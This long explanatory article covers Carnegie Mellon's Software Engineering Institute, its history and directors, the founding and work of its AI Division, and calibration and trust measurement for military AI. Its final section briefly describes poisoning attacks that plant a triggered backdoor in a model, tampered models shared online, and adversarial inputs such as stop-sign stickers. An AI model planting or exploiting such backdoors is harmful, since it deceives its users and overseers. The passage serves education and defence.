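# The AI Division of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Its Leaders

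## The institute, its sponsor and its directors before the AI Division

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a research centre in Pittsburgh that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. Its AI Division, created in 2021, works on making AI reliable and secure enough for military and intelligence use. Matt Gaston, a computer scientist who spent ten years at the National Security Agency, directs the division, according to *Dr. Matt Gaston*, a profile by INSA, an intelligence and national security association. Jason M. Brown is succeeding Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force general who took the institute's top post in 2004. The university named Brown as the next director and chief executive on 2 November 2026, according to the SEI's *Carnegie Mellon University Names Jason Brown Next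 Director and CEO* (2026).

When Carnegie Mellon University advertised for an institute director in 2026, it listed three technical divisions: the AI Division, the CERT Division for cybersecurity, and the Software Solutions Division, which works on how the government buys, builds and maintains complex software. The heads of all three report to the institute's director, who reports to Theresa Mayer, the university's vice president for research. According to the notice, the institute had about 553 staff.

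### Why the Pentagon wanted a software institute

The institute grew out of problems with weapons software. Larry Druffel, who directed it for ten years, writes in an official history, *A Technical History of the SEI* (2017), that the Department of Defense had once led the world in applying computers but lost that lead in the 1970s. Military code had to control sensors and other devices within milliseconds, so programmers wrote it in low-level languages, some used by only one service. This ruled out newer tools and made systems hard to connect. Engineers also fixed the hardware design before anyone considered the software, because they assumed software could adapt to anything. Systems then reached the field late, over budget, and with computers one or two generations old.

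The department also had few specialists of its own when it developed Ada, a common programming language, in the late 1970s, and its existing research centres concentrated on space, radar, electronics and logistics. In 1982 a joint task force proposed a software institute that would be a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which the government pays for and an outside organisation runs. Nobody had created an FFRDC for 20 years and the idea met resistance, so the department convened a panel of senior industry and university figures, who backed it. Seven university-led groups bid in 1984, and Carnegie Mellon won that December. Its first five-year contract was worth $100 million.

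The new institute's main task was what its founders called technology transition, which meant getting practising engineers to use methods that already worked in research and providing the training, tools and demonstrations they needed to do so. *Taking Software Methodologies to the Next Level* (Parodi, 2001) summed up the charter as moving software from ad hoc, labour-intensive work to a well-managed discipline.

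The best-known result was the Capability Maturity Model, which later became Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI). To grade organisations rather than programs, assessors examine how a contractor plans, tracks and checks its work, then rate the contractor at one of five levels. At the first level, success depends on individual effort and each project starts afresh. At the second, the organisation manages projects well enough to repeat an earlier success on similar work. The third requires a documented process across the whole organisation, the fourth adds measurement, and the fifth requires using those measurements to keep improving. The Software Engineering Institute said CMMI was meant to improve long-term business performance by making processes more mature.

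Blaise Durante, a senior Air Force acquisition official, explains in a foreword to Druffel's history how the institute and Air Force staff built a short review method on CMMI. Program offices used it to check whether contractors were working at the capability level they had described in their proposals. Robert Kent, the Air Force manager who set the institute up, writes in another foreword that the maturity models "have fundamentally changed the industry." Both men knew the work firsthand, but as its customer and its sponsor they were not independent, and the institute's own staff wrote the book. A high CMMI level is good evidence that a contractor works in an orderly way but only indirect evidence that a particular software program is correct.

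Nielsen later used this history to justify the AI Division. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (2021), he said the division's goal of turning AI systems from "one-time, custom-crafted solutions" into repeatable and reliable ones was "similar" to the institute's goal in 1984. The precedent supports this goal more than any particular method of reaching it. Much of an AI model's behaviour comes from its training data and can shift when its inputs do, so careful development determines less of that behaviour than it does for conventional code.

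### What the arrangement permits and forbids

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rulebook, sets the rules for these centres. Under section 35.017, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a centre meets a special long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. To do this, it gets access that ordinary contractors do not, including to suppliers' proprietary data. The SEI can therefore examine a company's system on the government's behalf, which the company would be unlikely to let a competitor do.

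In return, the centre accepts restrictions. It must act in the public interest "with objectivity and independence," avoid organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsoring agency, according to the text of the rule carried in February 2026 by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations. The government does not intend the centre to use its privileged access to compete with private firms. The centre may work for customers other than its sponsor where the law allows. A 2025 overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation places the rules in their own subpart, and the contents of *FAR Part 35* (2025) include separate sections on reviewing a centre, terminating one, and limiting the creation of new ones.

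Several bodies share control of the SEI. Carnegie Mellon operates it and employs its director. An Air Force office at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts administers the contract, and a Defense Department sponsoring agreement sets the mission, scope and operating policy, according to the institute's *Work with Us*. The department renewed the contract in 2025, and it now runs to June 2030, according to Keller's *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence*. By Druffel's account, technical oversight moved from the Air Force to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1987, to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1988, and back to the Secretary's office in 1998. A committee of senior defense officials and military officers reviews and approves the institute's strategy and annual plan.

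Congress funds the institute's core work through a budget line, and individual offices and agencies pay for their own projects. The founders meant 60 percent of the core money to go to technology transition, 20 percent to direct help for defense programs, and 10 percent each to research and education. But some program offices began to treat the direct help as free labour, so the Air Force manager encouraged the institute to charge for it, and paid projects came to dominate. In 2010 the sponsor told the institute to focus the core money on research and some workforce development. For fiscal year 2017 the institute reported that 51 percent of its funding came from the Defense Department, 45 percent from the Department of Homeland Security and other federal bodies, and 4 percent from outside the federal government.

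The institute describes its research and analysis as "objective and independent" and free from conflict of interest. The claim has some substance with respect to companies, because the SEI does not bid against the firms whose work it examines. A program manager who wants to know whether a contractor's software works therefore has reason to prefer the SEI's opinion to a vendor's. Industry money complicates this a little. One sentence of the 2026 job notice for the next director called for both partnerships in which companies "invest real dollars" and stronger neutrality.

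The institute's independence from its sponsor is weaker. The department approves the institute's yearly plan, reviews the institute before each contract renewal, and rewrote its mission in 2010. DARPA commissioned the 1994 review while it was the overseer, and the panel praised the institute and endorsed renewal. The university stands between the department and the staff, which helps, and Druffel's history carries a notice that its opinions are the author's and not necessarily the department's. An institute in this position can tell its sponsor that a system fails its tests, but it is much less well placed to say publicly that the sponsor should not want the system at all.

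### The directors up to Nielsen

That relationship was strained in the first two years. Angel Jordan, then the university's provost, recalls in a foreword to Druffel's history that a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist served as acting director until a national search produced a permanent one. After about a year, "problems of assimilation and different cultures" set in, and the new director resigned. Kent recalls that two directors were replaced in the first year of operation, under pressure from the department, universities and industry. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 19*, Humphrey, who wrote the institute's influential book *Managing the Software Process*, said that dissatisfied overseers, apparently on the sponsor's side, issued a list of ten things the institute had to do and fired the director. The technical staff had rebelled against him too. The accounts differ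 on whether he resigned or was fired, but all of them describe leaders who could not stay once the institute's backers lost confidence in them.

Jordan, who served twice as acting director, gives the dates after that:

| Director | Term |
|---|---|
| Larry Druffel | 1986–1996 |
| Stephen E. Cross | 1996–2002 |
| Angel Jordan (acting) | 2003 |
| Paul Nielsen | from 2004 |

Druffel had helped conceive the institute while working at the Defense Department and was a software executive in California when the university recruited him. Humphrey recalled that Druffel had been leading the search committee for the post.

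Nielsen had also worked for the sponsor. He spent 32 years in the Air Force and retired as a major general commanding the Air Force Research Laboratory, where he managed about 10,000 people and a yearly budget of about $3.5 billion. Under him, the institute's annual funding more than tripled and its total funding came to nearly $3 billion, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Paul Nielsen to Conclude Over Two Decades of Guiding the SEI's Growth*. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Paul D. Nielsen, PhD*, he also sat on the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, from 2013 to 2021 while running the institute, and co-chaired the board's 2015 study of autonomy. He was therefore helping to shape the department's thinking on autonomous systems some years before the institute had an AI division.

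Division directors can outlast the people above them. Richard Pethia led the CERT Division from its beginnings in 1988, after the Morris worm spread across the early internet, until 2017. His tenure overlapped with that of everyone in the table. Bobbie Stempfley followed him, and in April 2021 the Software Engineering Institute (2021) announced the appointment of Gregory Touhill, a former federal chief information security officer.

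### Gaston and the Emerging Technology Center

Before joining the institute, Gaston worked for customers of the institute and for one of their suppliers. The Software Engineering Institute's *Matt Gaston, Ph.D* lists service in the US Air Force and ten years at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, where he became technical director of its Advanced Analysis Laboratory. He then became director of research at Viz, a business area of the contractor General Dynamics, and led research for a division that built battle management systems. During those years he also sat on an advisory board for a Sandia National Laboratory project on analysing very large networks. He has a mathematics degree from Notre Dame and a doctorate in computer science from the University of Maryland Baltimore County, and has published on complex networks, machine learning, systems of interacting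 agents, and operations research.

He joined the SEI in 2011 and became director of its Emerging Technology Center, which looked for military and other government uses of new software technology. Under him, the center's research expanded to include advanced computing, applied AI and machine learning, and human-machine interaction.

Two projects from 2017 show the center's range. One was a study of cyber intelligence, the analysis of threats in computer networks, for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Intelligence Community News' *SEI seeks participants for ODNI-sponsored cyber intelligence study* (2017) carried the center's call for organisations to take part. The other was an attempt to measure a person's heart rate from video. Such methods usually detect the faint changes in skin colour that come with each pulse of blood, which movement easily obscures. According to the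 Software Engineering Institute (2017), Satya Venneti and her colleagues wanted algorithms that would work in real time on people walking through places such as border and airport checkpoints. Her team combined several techniques for locating facial landmarks, with help from two vision researchers on the university's main campus. The institute called the work exploratory. In the same year it ran projects on measuring the performance of large machine-learning platforms and on trust between people and autonomous systems, both of which later became central to the AI Division.

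### Terms for judging an AI system

*AI engineering* is the SEI's name for the discipline of building and running AI systems by repeatable methods that fit a user's needs. It draws on systems engineering, software engineering, computer science and human-centred design. *Test and evaluation* means measuring whether a system performs as required, before and after it enters use. For a system that reads heart rates at a checkpoint, this means comparing its readings with those of a medical sensor, first in the laboratory and then at the checkpoint.

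*Robustness* is a system's ability to keep performing when inputs or surroundings differ from those its developers built it on, such as when the light is poor or a scarf half hides a face. Sherman (2023), in *SEI Overview*, pairs robustness with security and asks that a system operate reliably "when faced with uncertainty or threat," which includes deliberate attempts to fool it. *Assurance* is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system for a stated use. For example, good results on seated volunteers might justify using a system in a clinic but not on a moving crowd.

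If the system also sorts travellers into "normal pulse" and "raised pulse," it is a classifier, a model that assigns inputs to categories, and it may attach a confidence to each answer. *Classifier calibration* is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. In a perfectly calibrated model, answers with confidence *p* are correct with probability *p*, so 80 percent of the answers with 80 percent confidence are correct. A model can be fairly accurate but badly calibrated, for example if it is right nine times in ten but always assigns 99 percent confidence.

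*Calibrated trust* means that a person's reliance on a system matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. A guard who accepts every reading trusts the system too much, but ignoring every reading makes it useless. Accurate confidence figures help the guard only if the display shows them and the guard has learned when to doubt them.

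## How AI engineering became a programme and a division, 2018 to 2021

### The 2019 workshop and the eleven practices

The SEI calls human-centered AI, scalable AI, and robust and secure AI its three pillars. In *The Beginnings of AI Engineering*, a slide presentation given at an MIT Lincoln Laboratory workshop, Gaston (2021) traced them to a 2019 workshop called AI Engineering for Defense and National Security.

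Also in 2019, Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya published *AI Engineering*, which set out 11 "foundational practices" for officials deciding whether and how to use AI. They first advised readers to make sure the problem needs AI, because a simpler method may work better. Much of the technical content is in four practices, which cover data, record-keeping, uncertain output and the links between a system's parts.

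Horneman and colleagues recommend that a team check its data for as long as its AI system runs. In a system that finds vehicles in aerial photographs, for example, a change of file format can stop the system from reading new images, an adversary can slip false examples into the training set, and having few pictures of one type of truck leaves the model weak at recognizing that truck. They also recommend defining checkpoints that tie each result to the input, the model version and the training data behind it. If the model mistakes a bus for a truck in March and the team retrains it in April, investigators will need the March version to explain the mistake.

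The model's answers are also uncertain, so the team has to decide how the display will show that uncertainty and whether the mission can tolerate it. Finally, the team should keep the parts of the system "loosely coupled," so that it can replace one without rebuilding the others. Machine learning makes this harder because parts that share data can affect each other in unplanned ways. If retraining raises the vehicle detector's scores, an alarm set to go off at 0.8 will go off more often, even though nobody has changed the alarm.

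The advice is sensible but rests on the staff's own experience. Horneman and colleagues cited no studies, even for their statement that teams underestimate the resources they need "nine out of ten times." They also wrote that established software engineering principles apply to AI, and that AI only makes some familiar concerns worse.

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, emphasized the differences more. In *Campaign for an AI Ready Force*, from October 2019, the board wrote that AI "does not come out of development as a finished program" and has to enter real use to improve.

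### Intelligence money and a new division

On 14 October 2020 the Software Engineering Institute (2020) announced that it would lead a national initiative in AI engineering, with funding and guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The institute promised tools, practices, processes and a multi-year research roadmap, and invited other organisations to take part. It gave no budget or end date. Its main reason for the initiative was that developers often deployed AI quickly, in forms that others found hard to replicate, verify or validate.

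The institute also pointed to a "growing call" for the discipline, giving two examples. A Defense Innovation Board report on AI principles had recommended growing the field. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, said in mid-2020 that the ODNI project would help create a framework for testing AI. The second example is weaker evidence of demand because the commission was commenting on the project the institute was announcing.

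Gaston made the case to a defense audience at the institute's 2020 research review. His panel included Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who had just taken over the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor. According to the Software Engineering Institute (2020), the panel would examine how the state of defense AI "calls for the creation of a discipline," so the organisers had already decided that one was needed.

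The institute released a white paper on each pillar on 30 June 2021, and Carnegie Mellon University announced the AI Division the next day, with Gaston as its director. The division was to study applied AI and the practical engineering of AI systems, building on work that the Emerging Technology Center had started. Gaston said he wanted to start new projects, work with AI researchers across the university, and build a community of collaborators in government, industry and academia.

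### The three pillars

Rachel Dzombak, who led the institute's AI engineering work, said the white papers "state the open questions we see in the field" (Edwards, 2021, *Carnegie Mellon’s SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering*).

*Human-centered AI* concerns the people who work with a system and the setting they use it in. Smith (2022), in *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI*, cited the white paper for questions about how people and AI systems learn that the context has shifted, stay clear about the purpose of an operation, and adapt as conditions change. Van Deusen and Dzombak (2021), in *Human-Centered AI*, took further difficulties from the same paper: people will work beside AI in unfamiliar and unpredictable places, and designers lack guidelines for deciding how much oversight a system needs. They recommended that people be able to appeal, override and reverse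 an AI system's significant decisions. Reversal is possible for a decision about someone's promotion but not for a missile strike, so people must be able to override a weapon system before it acts.

According to Edwards, the white paper on *robust and secure AI* called for more robust components and systems, designs that anticipate the security problems of modern AI, and better ways to test and analyse AI. The following year, Turri, Dzombak and colleagues at the institute (2022) asked in *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* how to tell whether a system that changes over time still does its job, how to certify it as safe, and how to choose what to test when testers cannot test everything. They suggested starting from the risks.

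*Scalable AI* covers the size, speed and complexity of what a mission needs. The white paper discussed the management of data and models, algorithms and infrastructure, and the spread of AI development across an organisation. Turri and colleagues asked whether teams can reuse data and models on new problems, and whether a system can grow to serve an enterprise or shrink to fit a small device in the field. Gaston's slide on the subject cited OpenAI's 2018 estimate that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At the other extreme, it named the Black Hornet Nano, a hand-sized reconnaissance drone that can carry very little computing hardware.

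Dzombak told Edwards's readers that teams that put the pillars in place from the start are "more likely to build systems that achieve mission outcomes." Comparing projects that followed the pillars with similar projects that did not could test this claim, but the institute's 2021 presentations included no such comparison.

### Gaston's argument for more than software engineering

Gaston explained the reasoning behind the new field in his November 2021 slides. In traditional software, a programmer writes explicit instructions, and engineers can break the program into parts and work out what it will do. A machine learning model gets its behaviour from data. The work is empirical because developers learn what the model does mostly by running it. The model is also opaque, since they cannot work out its behaviour from its internal numbers. Gaston concluded that traditional software and systems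 engineering are "critical" for reliable AI but leave gaps.

For example, a programmer might write a rule that a vehicle brakes when its radar detects an object within 20 metres. A tester can check the rule at 19, 20 and 21 metres and be fairly sure about the distances on either side. A model that recognises pedestrians in camera images has no such boundary to check. Turri and colleagues pointed out that it may handle one image correctly and fail on a similar one, so no practical number of tests covers every case.

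Gaston drew the contrast a little too sharply when he listed traditional software as deterministic and machine learning as unpredictable. A trained image classifier usually gives the same answer every time it gets the same image, but nobody can work out in advance what it will do with a new one. Large conventional programs can also behave in ways their engineers didn't expect. His conclusion still holds because he claimed only that the older methods are necessary but not sufficient. He supported it with a September 2021 paper on machine learning safety by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, who wrote that "we cannot rely exclusively on previous hardware and software engineering practices."

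For evidence of real failures, Gaston cited 74 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had devised a scheme that sorts the causes into three kinds:

- *Specification:* the system did not do what its designer or operator really intended. Turri and colleagues give an example that fits. Facebook measured social connection by time spent and posts interacted with, and its algorithm learned to show people posts that upset or angered them.
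- *Robustness:* the system became unsafe because its surroundings or its inputs changed.
- *Assurance:* people could not adequately monitor or control the system while it was running.

The cases show that each kind of failure happens, but not how often AI fails, because nobody counted the systems that worked. They also don't show whether better engineering would have prevented any particular failure.

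Gaston then placed the pillars next to these causes and the four problems in the Hendrycks paper, which are robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. Alignment means getting a model to pursue what people actually want, so it is closest to specification. Monitoring means spotting hazards in a running system, which is close to assurance. External safety concerns dangers in how people and institutions handle AI, such as cyberattacks. The overlap suggests that the institute was working on problems safety researchers also considered serious. The overlap is weaker for the scalable pillar, since a system can grow to serve a whole organisation without becoming safer.

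### Why 99 percent accuracy can mean nothing

Gaston's most concrete example was image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a picture as road, car, pedestrian and so on. He credited the idea to Martial Hebert, the dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science, and compared two ways of scoring such a model. *Pixel accuracy* is the share of all pixels that the model labels correctly. *Intersection over union* measures how much the model's labels overlap with the correct ones. For pedestrians, it is the number of pixels labelled pedestrian in both sets, divided by the number labelled pedestrian in at least one.

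The following numbers are illustrative. A picture has 10,000 pixels, and a pedestrian fills 100 of them.

| What the model does | Pixel accuracy | Overlap on the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the pedestrian and gets everything else right | 9,900 / 10,000 = 99% | 0 / 100 = 0% |
| Finds half of the pedestrian and gets everything else right | 9,950 / 10,000 = 99.5% | 50 / 100 = 50% |
| Finds the whole pedestrian but also marks 100 pixels of road | 9,900 / 10,000 = 99% | 100 / 200 = 50% |

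The first model has the same pixel accuracy as the third, which finds all of the pedestrian, yet a car that relied on the first could run the pedestrian over. The background is so large that the error barely affects pixel accuracy. Overlap distinguishes these two models, but it gives the second and third the same score, even though the third, which marks too much, might be the better choice for a car.

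The choice of measure therefore depends on the job. Turri and colleagues describe a system that detects military vehicles from above. On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms are the bigger worry because they can overwhelm someone who has to decide quickly. In long-term surveillance, analysts have time to dismiss false alarms, and a missed vehicle may be the more serious error. Engineers can often trade one error for the other by changing the score at which the system reports a vehicle. Gaston's list of things to weigh against accuracy included robustness, the amount of computing required, how well people can interpret the model, and the size, weight and power of the device that runs it.

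### Guidelines for the Defense Innovation Unit

Some of the human-centered work went into *Responsible AI Guidelines in Practice*, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) published in 2021. The DIU brings commercial technology into the military. Its Jared Dunnmon, Bryce Goodman and Peter Kirechu wrote the guidelines with Carol Smith and Alex Van Deusen of the SEI. In February 2020 the Defense Department had adopted ethical principles requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Van Deusen and Dzombak presented the guidelines as a way to build such principles into the development process.

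The guidelines divide a project into planning, development and deployment. Planning might include the questions that Van Deusen and Dzombak themselves recommend for a new project: what problem the team is solving and for whom, who could be hurt, and what would happen if it did not use AI. If tests reveal errors during development, the team can return to an earlier version of the system, especially in high-risk missions, or revise the training data. Turri and colleagues cite the guidelines for both remedies. The team can only return to an earlier version if it has kept one, as the SEI's 2019 practices advised. Smith recommended continuously monitoring deployed systems for bias, brittleness, and signs that incoming data no longer resembles the training data.

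Answering questions like these makes a team think about its choices and gives a reviewer something to inspect. The questions do not set a maximum acceptable error rate, so two teams could answer them equally carefully and still disagree about whether to deploy.

### The claim that 85 percent of AI projects fail

The Software Engineering Institute promoted the initiative with the claim that "around 85% of AI projects fail to move from conceptualization to implementation." The sentence appeared on the institute's page for an April 2021 webcast by Gaston and Dzombak, and it opened GovEvents' notice for the webcast, *AI Engineering*. The only source given on either page was "recent estimates."

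The likely origin is a February 2018 forecast by the research firm Gartner (2018) that through 2022, 85 percent of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams managing them. IBM's *Is your data AI-ready?* attributes the same forecast to a report published five weeks earlier, on 9 January. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*, a book excerpt, notes that many articles changed the prediction to say that 85 percent of projects "fail to deliver," but adds that the source is hard to establish with certainty.

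If Gartner was the source, its prediction of how many projects would give wrong results had become, by 2021, an estimate of how many were never reaching use. Gartner could hardly have measured a failure rate, because only 4 percent of chief information officers in the survey it published with the forecast had implemented AI.

A paper published by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, cites the news site VentureBeat for a similar figure, that about 87 percent of machine learning models never reach production. But a successful project may try dozens of models and keep one, so the share of abandoned models is a poor measure of the share of failed projects. By September 2021 the Software Engineering Institute was asking why "most AI deployments fail," which is a different claim, because a deployed system is already in use. None of these figures shows how many AI projects failed in those years, though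 many may well have.

### Whether AI needed its own discipline

Even a high failure rate would not show that AI needed a new discipline, because existing fields might already have had the remedies, and some did. Computer vision researchers were using intersection over union long before Gaston's talk. Machine learning researchers had studied classifier calibration, and Google engineers had described in 2015 how hidden dependencies on data make machine learning systems costly to maintain. Software practitioners had already developed continuous delivery for machine learning, a method for getting models into production. Gaston used a diagram of this method and asked where test and evaluation belonged in it.

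The better argument for AI engineering is that different people had these skills. Turri and colleagues describe designers, data scientists, software engineers and operators who work separately and misunderstand one another, and testers who cannot see where the training data came from. The problem can be worse in defense, where one organisation may build the model and another test it. Turri and colleagues wanted testing to run through every phase of a project. Shared terms and practices could help, whether or not they are called a discipline.

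Institute staff also stressed continuity with established software engineering. The Software Engineering Institute told a 2021 Defense Department meeting that "AI-enabled systems are software systems!" and that disciplined software engineering and cybersecurity were essential starting points. The essay *tl;dr* (2024), written elsewhere at Carnegie Mellon, draws on a university course in software engineering for AI-based systems and builds on an earlier argument that software engineering should adapt to embrace AI. According to its subtitle, AI will not "devour" software engineering.

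Outside researchers gave the SEI some support. *A Case Study on AI Engineering Practices* (2023), about the development of an automated stock trading system, agreed that AI systems need new practices, described the field as "starting to form," and used the institute's definition. In June 2023 the institute and a federal working group held a workshop on software engineering and AI engineering together, according to NITRD's *SPSQ CMU Software AI Engineering Workshop Report 2024* (2024). There is a strong case for new methods but a weaker one for a separate discipline, since much of what the institute called AI engineering could as easily have been a branch of software engineering.

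### What the initiative produced

The initiative's clearest products are the three white papers and a definition of AI engineering that others have used. In 2022 the institute hosted a symposium on AI engineering with co-organisers from Duke University, SRI International and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The same group of staff produced the DIU guidelines under a different sponsor. The institute does not appear to have published the multi-year roadmap it promised in 2020.

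There is little public evidence of ODNI's support after 2021. Edwards described the initiative as ODNI-sponsored that July. In October, Dzombak (2021) wrote in *AI Engineering* that "our National Initiative" aimed to define and share best practices. When she and Van Deusen reused the sentence later that year, they replaced those words with "our AI engineering work." The Software Engineering Institute continued the work itself, and in September 2022 it said it had "begun formalizing" the field, as it had done for software engineering in the 1980s. In an undated job advertisement, the institute says the AI Division leads a "community-wide movement" to mature AI engineering for defense. When the institute and the Defense Department set up a centre for trustworthy AI, Nielsen cited the institute's work on the discipline as a reason it was well placed to support the effort, according to Carnegie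 Mellon University. The initiative seems to have merged into the division's ordinary work, and there is no public sign that ODNI still funds it as a separate programme.

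## Measuring trust and securing AI systems, 2021 to 2024

### Eric Heim and a model's confidence

A model's stated confidence can be badly wrong. In fiscal year 2021 Eric Heim, a machine learning researcher at the SEI, led Knowing When You Don't Know, a project on this problem. According to the institute's *Research Review 2021* (2021), his team wanted a model's output to show when the model was likely to be wrong, without losing accuracy or needing much more computing or training data. The team also wanted to find the causes of uncertainty and to build its methods into models that government organisations used.

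The review illustrates the idea with a robot that maps vehicles. If its model detects a friendly truck with a confidence of at least 0.5, the robot marks it on the map as friendly. Below 0.5, the robot can mark an unknown vehicle or move to get a better view. If the model is overconfident, the robot will mark some unknown trucks as friendly without moving to get a better view.

A common measure of the problem is *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers. For *N* answers in total and *n* in each group:

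expected calibration error = sum over groups of (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

In this illustration, with made-up numbers, a model labels 200 images.

| Confidence | Images | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The error is 0.10. All of it comes from the answers a user would be most inclined to accept.

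The measured error depends on how the images are grouped. If the model had got 80 of the images it rated at 60 percent right, each group would have a gap of 0.20, and the overall calibration error would also be 0.20. But putting all 200 images in one group would give 75 percent confidence, 75 percent accuracy and no error. A low error also doesn't make the confidence scores useful. A model that is right 65 percent of the time and always reports 65 percent has no calibration error, but its scores don't help users decide which answers to check. Researchers have responded with more measures, about ten new ones a year according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, criticizes the literature for concentrating on improving calibration and seldom explaining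 how, why and when it helps.

A model's calibration also depends on the data it is tested on. Engineers often correct overconfidence by rescaling a trained model's scores until they match its accuracy on labelled test images, but the same rescaling may be wrong for other images. If the test photographs show trucks on dry roads and the unit operates in snow, accuracy may fall while the scores stay high. Turri and colleagues cite a classifier that recognised cows by the grass around them and failed when the setting changed. Such a model could be well calibrated on pictures of pasture but confidently misidentify a cow on a beach. Calibration is also harder to check in the field, because checking it requires correct labels, and a unit may not learn for weeks what a vehicle in a photograph was.

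Grace Lewis led a related SEI project on predicting when a deployed model would become less accurate. According to the review, companies usually retrained models at fixed intervals without monitoring their accuracy, so they risked replacing models too late or too often. Replacing a model in the field uses scarce bandwidth and can cause errors that disable the system. Lewis's team proposed measures that would predict when a model's accuracy would drop below a set level, and planned to test them on satellite images.

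### From the model to the operator

An operator can trust even a well-calibrated model too much. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) attributes the term "trust calibration" to Lee and See, two automation researchers. In the illustration above, a soldier who accepts every answer will be wrong about 40 of the images scored at 60 percent, although those scores were accurate. A soldier can also have calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model, for example by learning that this model is right only 70 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent.

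In 2023 the SEI and the Pentagon's research and engineering office launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to study this relationship. According to Carnegie Mellon University, there were no established standards for testing or measuring calibrated trust in AI. The center was to work with every branch of the military and develop both the standards and methods for producing the evidence needed for assurance. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, said its case studies would involve people in live, virtual and simulated settings.

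An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey set out to measure trust in AI-enabled weapons. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe collecting data from 114 soldiers at six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop war game | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with those expected by 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Examined four drone systems and watched live fire |
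| Virtual environment | 26 | Used an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot in simulation |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained on new systems and used them in mock battles over three weeks |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning systems in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18) or trained on an armed four-legged robot (6) |

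Researchers have to compare trust with how well the system performs to find out whether it is calibrated. The virtual environment suited this because the team could record both the soldiers' reliance on the weapons and their performance. At the live fire event, three groups used the drone with different levels of success, which could have shown whether trust followed performance, but the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six soldiers aligned its weapon and finished a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the drone failures an important data point on trust. They did not report how closely trust matched performance at any event, and they were still collecting and analysing data.

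The researchers also had trouble with the questionnaire. Existing trust surveys drew mostly on civilians and on young service members with little field experience, so the laboratory wrote its own. The new survey asked soldiers to choose between an AI system and a "battle buddy" for jobs such as providing covering fire or avoiding harm to their own side. The researchers ran a factor analysis, which looks for sets of questions that people answer in similar ways. Three of the four factors made sense: how well the device followed the mission plan, how dangerous it seemed, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust that counted negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust," perhaps partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. The analysis used data from 67 soldiers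 at three events, a small sample for this method.

The finding is useful because it shows that the survey scores should not be treated as settled. Two years after the launch, the center's partner still had no dependable questionnaire for trust in weapons. In its 2022 strategy for responsible AI, as Mezzacappa and colleagues note, the Pentagon aims to "ensure warfighter trust" through training, testing, monitoring and measures of a model's confidence. That aim can conflict with calibrated trust, because a soldier who has watched three drones break might reasonably trust them less.

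While this work continued, the center published guidance that development teams can already use, whether or not the Army's survey succeeds. In April 2025, Andrew Mellinger and three co-authors released a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), an entry in an online research log. The guidebook covers the trustworthiness of the system and the trust of its operator, and has companion guides on designing human-machine teams and planning tests. *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025), published that August, draws on existing academic work to set out the steps for preparing a system's data, with the strengths, weaknesses and software tools for each.

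Defense testers outside the center were also working on the distinction between trust and trustworthiness. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) offered them working definitions of both, and argued that an evaluation should examine how people come to trust the technology as well as the technology itself.

### Attacks that make a model learn, do or reveal the wrong thing

Heim's project dealt mainly with unintended errors, while the AI Division's Adversarial Machine Learning Lab studies errors that attackers cause deliberately. In a teaching script, the Software Engineering Institute (2023) sorted attacks by whether they make a model learn, do or reveal the wrong thing. The institute's 2021 review credits the scheme to John Beieler, who presented it at a technical meeting in 2019.

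A model *learns* the wrong thing when an attacker tampers with its training data or with an existing model that developers build on. For example, it might classify traffic signs normally except when a sign has a particular mark. If the attacker posts a tampered model online, anyone who downloads it may get the same fault.

A model *does* the wrong thing when an attacker changes its input during use. Stickers on a stop sign can cause a car's model to classify it as a speed limit sign. In a well-known experiment, researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and a model labelled it a gibbon even though people still saw a panda.

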